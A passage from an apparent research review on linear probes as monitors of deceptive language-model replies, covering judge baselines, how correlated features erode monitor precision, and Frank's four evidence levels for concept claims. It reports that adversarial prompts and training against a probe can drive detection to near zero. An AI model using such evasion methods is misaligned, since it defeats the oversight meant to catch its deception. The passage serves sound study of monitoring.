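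Goldowsky-Dill et al. and Boxo et al. used GPT-4o as a text-only baseline. A language-model judge shows whether a capable reader can recognise deception in the text. Its accuracy depends partly on its own knowledge, and GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than its smaller version on the same arguments. But a judge that hasn't been trained on the dataset may miss patterns that a word-frequency classifier could learn, such as a phrase that a model uses mostly when defending wrong answers. A probe that beats the judge may therefore still depend on such a pattern.

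### When detection is all that matters

Boxo and colleagues compare their probe to a car's "check engine" light. The comparison suggests a defence for leaving out many of these checks. The light is useful if it comes on whenever there is a fault, even if it doesn't identify the fault. Similarly, a monitor has to flag deceptive replies reliably, but its direction doesn't have to represent deception. It can detect another feature instead, as long as that feature always appears with deception and rarely without it.

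How good such a monitor is depends on both the probe and the setting. Suppose the probe flags a share $a$ of replies that have the feature and a share $b$ of those that don't. Let $q_1$ be the share of deceptive replies that have the feature, and $q_0$ the share of honest ones. If the probe responds to nothing else, it flags $b+(a-b)q_1$ of the deceptive replies and $b+(a-b)q_0$ of the honest ones. The difference is

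$$(a-b)(q_1-q_0).$$

The first factor measures how well the probe detects the feature. The second measures how closely the feature accompanies deception, which can change even if the probe detects the feature equally well.

For example, a probe might flag 95% of deceptive replies and 1% of other replies in a setting where one reply in 1,000 is deceptive.

| Setting | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | Lies caught | Honest replies flagged | False alarms per lie caught |
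|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100% | 0% | 95% | 1% | 11 |
| Most lies lack the feature | 10% | 0% | 10% | 1% | 96 |
| Some honest replies have it | 100% | 5% | 95% | 5.7% | 60 |
| Both changes | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5.7% | about 550 |

*An invented example.*

Changes of this kind are realistic. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on mostly instructed lies, and those probes caught few of the spontaneous ones. Kumar points out that a user could accidentally disrupt a deception probe by asking the model to answer like a pirate. For backdoor probes, it is uncertain whether results from models that researchers have altered carry over to models that become deceptive by themselves.

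People can also break an association deliberately. Kumar cites Bailey and colleagues, whose adversarial additions to prompts reduced the share of cases that probes caught to nearly zero. Kumar also cites Gupta and Jenner, who trained models to keep deceiving while lowering a probe's score, and the score fell to chance. A probe that detects only a feature that accompanies deception may be especially vulnerable to such training, because the model can drop the feature and still lie.

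The defence is strongest when the accompanying feature is itself worth detecting. Kumar suggests that a probe for deceptive instructions could flag a model operating under them, even if its answer happens to be correct. But anyone who can read a model's activations can usually read its prompt too, and a text classifier might find the instruction more easily.

The condition "while it holds" is also hard to check. An operator who reviews only the flagged replies can count false alarms but not missed lies. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the operator would have to review about 50,000 randomly sampled replies to find 50 lies.

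The defence therefore justifies omitting comparisons with random directions and untrained networks when a monitor keeps working on new data. The monitor still needs tests on the kinds of lies and ordinary conversations it will encounter, with the threshold fixed beforehand. Its operator also needs a text-only comparison to know whether reading the activations adds anything.

### Frank's four levels

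Frank proposes that any study claiming that a model encodes a concept should state which of four levels its evidence reaches. The levels come from his work on political censorship.

| Level | Evidence | Conclusion, according to Frank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The probe separates its training examples | The model distinguishes the categories |
| 2 | The probe works on a category absent from training | The model encodes a general concept |
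| 3 | Removing the probe's direction changes behaviour | The direction is causally involved |
| 4 | The way the model fails after removal is informative | The failures reveal what the direction encodes |

The standard would make it harder to present training accuracy as evidence of a concept. But the first conclusion is too strong for small datasets, because Frank's probes also separated shuffled labels. The second is too strong as well, because a correlated feature, such as the link to China in Frank's data, can also be present in the held-out category.

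Frank's evidence for the third level shows why an intervention needs a precise description. He subtracts $\alpha$ times the activation's component along the direction, which multiplies that component by $1-\alpha$. Setting $\alpha=1$ deletes the component, but his main series of tests on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. At $\alpha=8$, where refusals disappeared, the component had reversed and become seven times as large. This shows that pushing hard against the direction changes behaviour, but not that the model behaves this way when the information is missing.

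Human reviewers also compared answers from three other models before and after the intervention. The number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and the number of evasive ones fell from six to four. This is weak support for Frank's claim that the models answer correctly once the direction is removed.

None of the six checks in the table covers the fourth level. After the intervention, 39% of Qwen3-8B's answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Pushing against a direction for refusing harmful requests produced no such substitutions in the same model. Frank infers that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries factual knowledge. The difference between the two directions makes general damage to the model a less likely explanation for the substitutions, although 19% of the answers were incoherent.

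The levels work better as separate entries in a report, alongside the controls for capacity and correlated features, because ranking papers by the highest level they reach would be misleading. Li and colleagues would rank above MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic because they steered their model, even though they tested their probe on a random split of one benchmark. The Anthropic team did not intervene on its model, but it tested its probe on a new distribution and ran several controls.

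Frank's study also supports reporting how many examples determine a direction, which the four levels don't require. In one model, Yi-1.5-9B, the direction for refusing harmful requests appeared almost parallel to the political direction when it was computed from eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts (cosine 0.83), but the cosine fell to 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.
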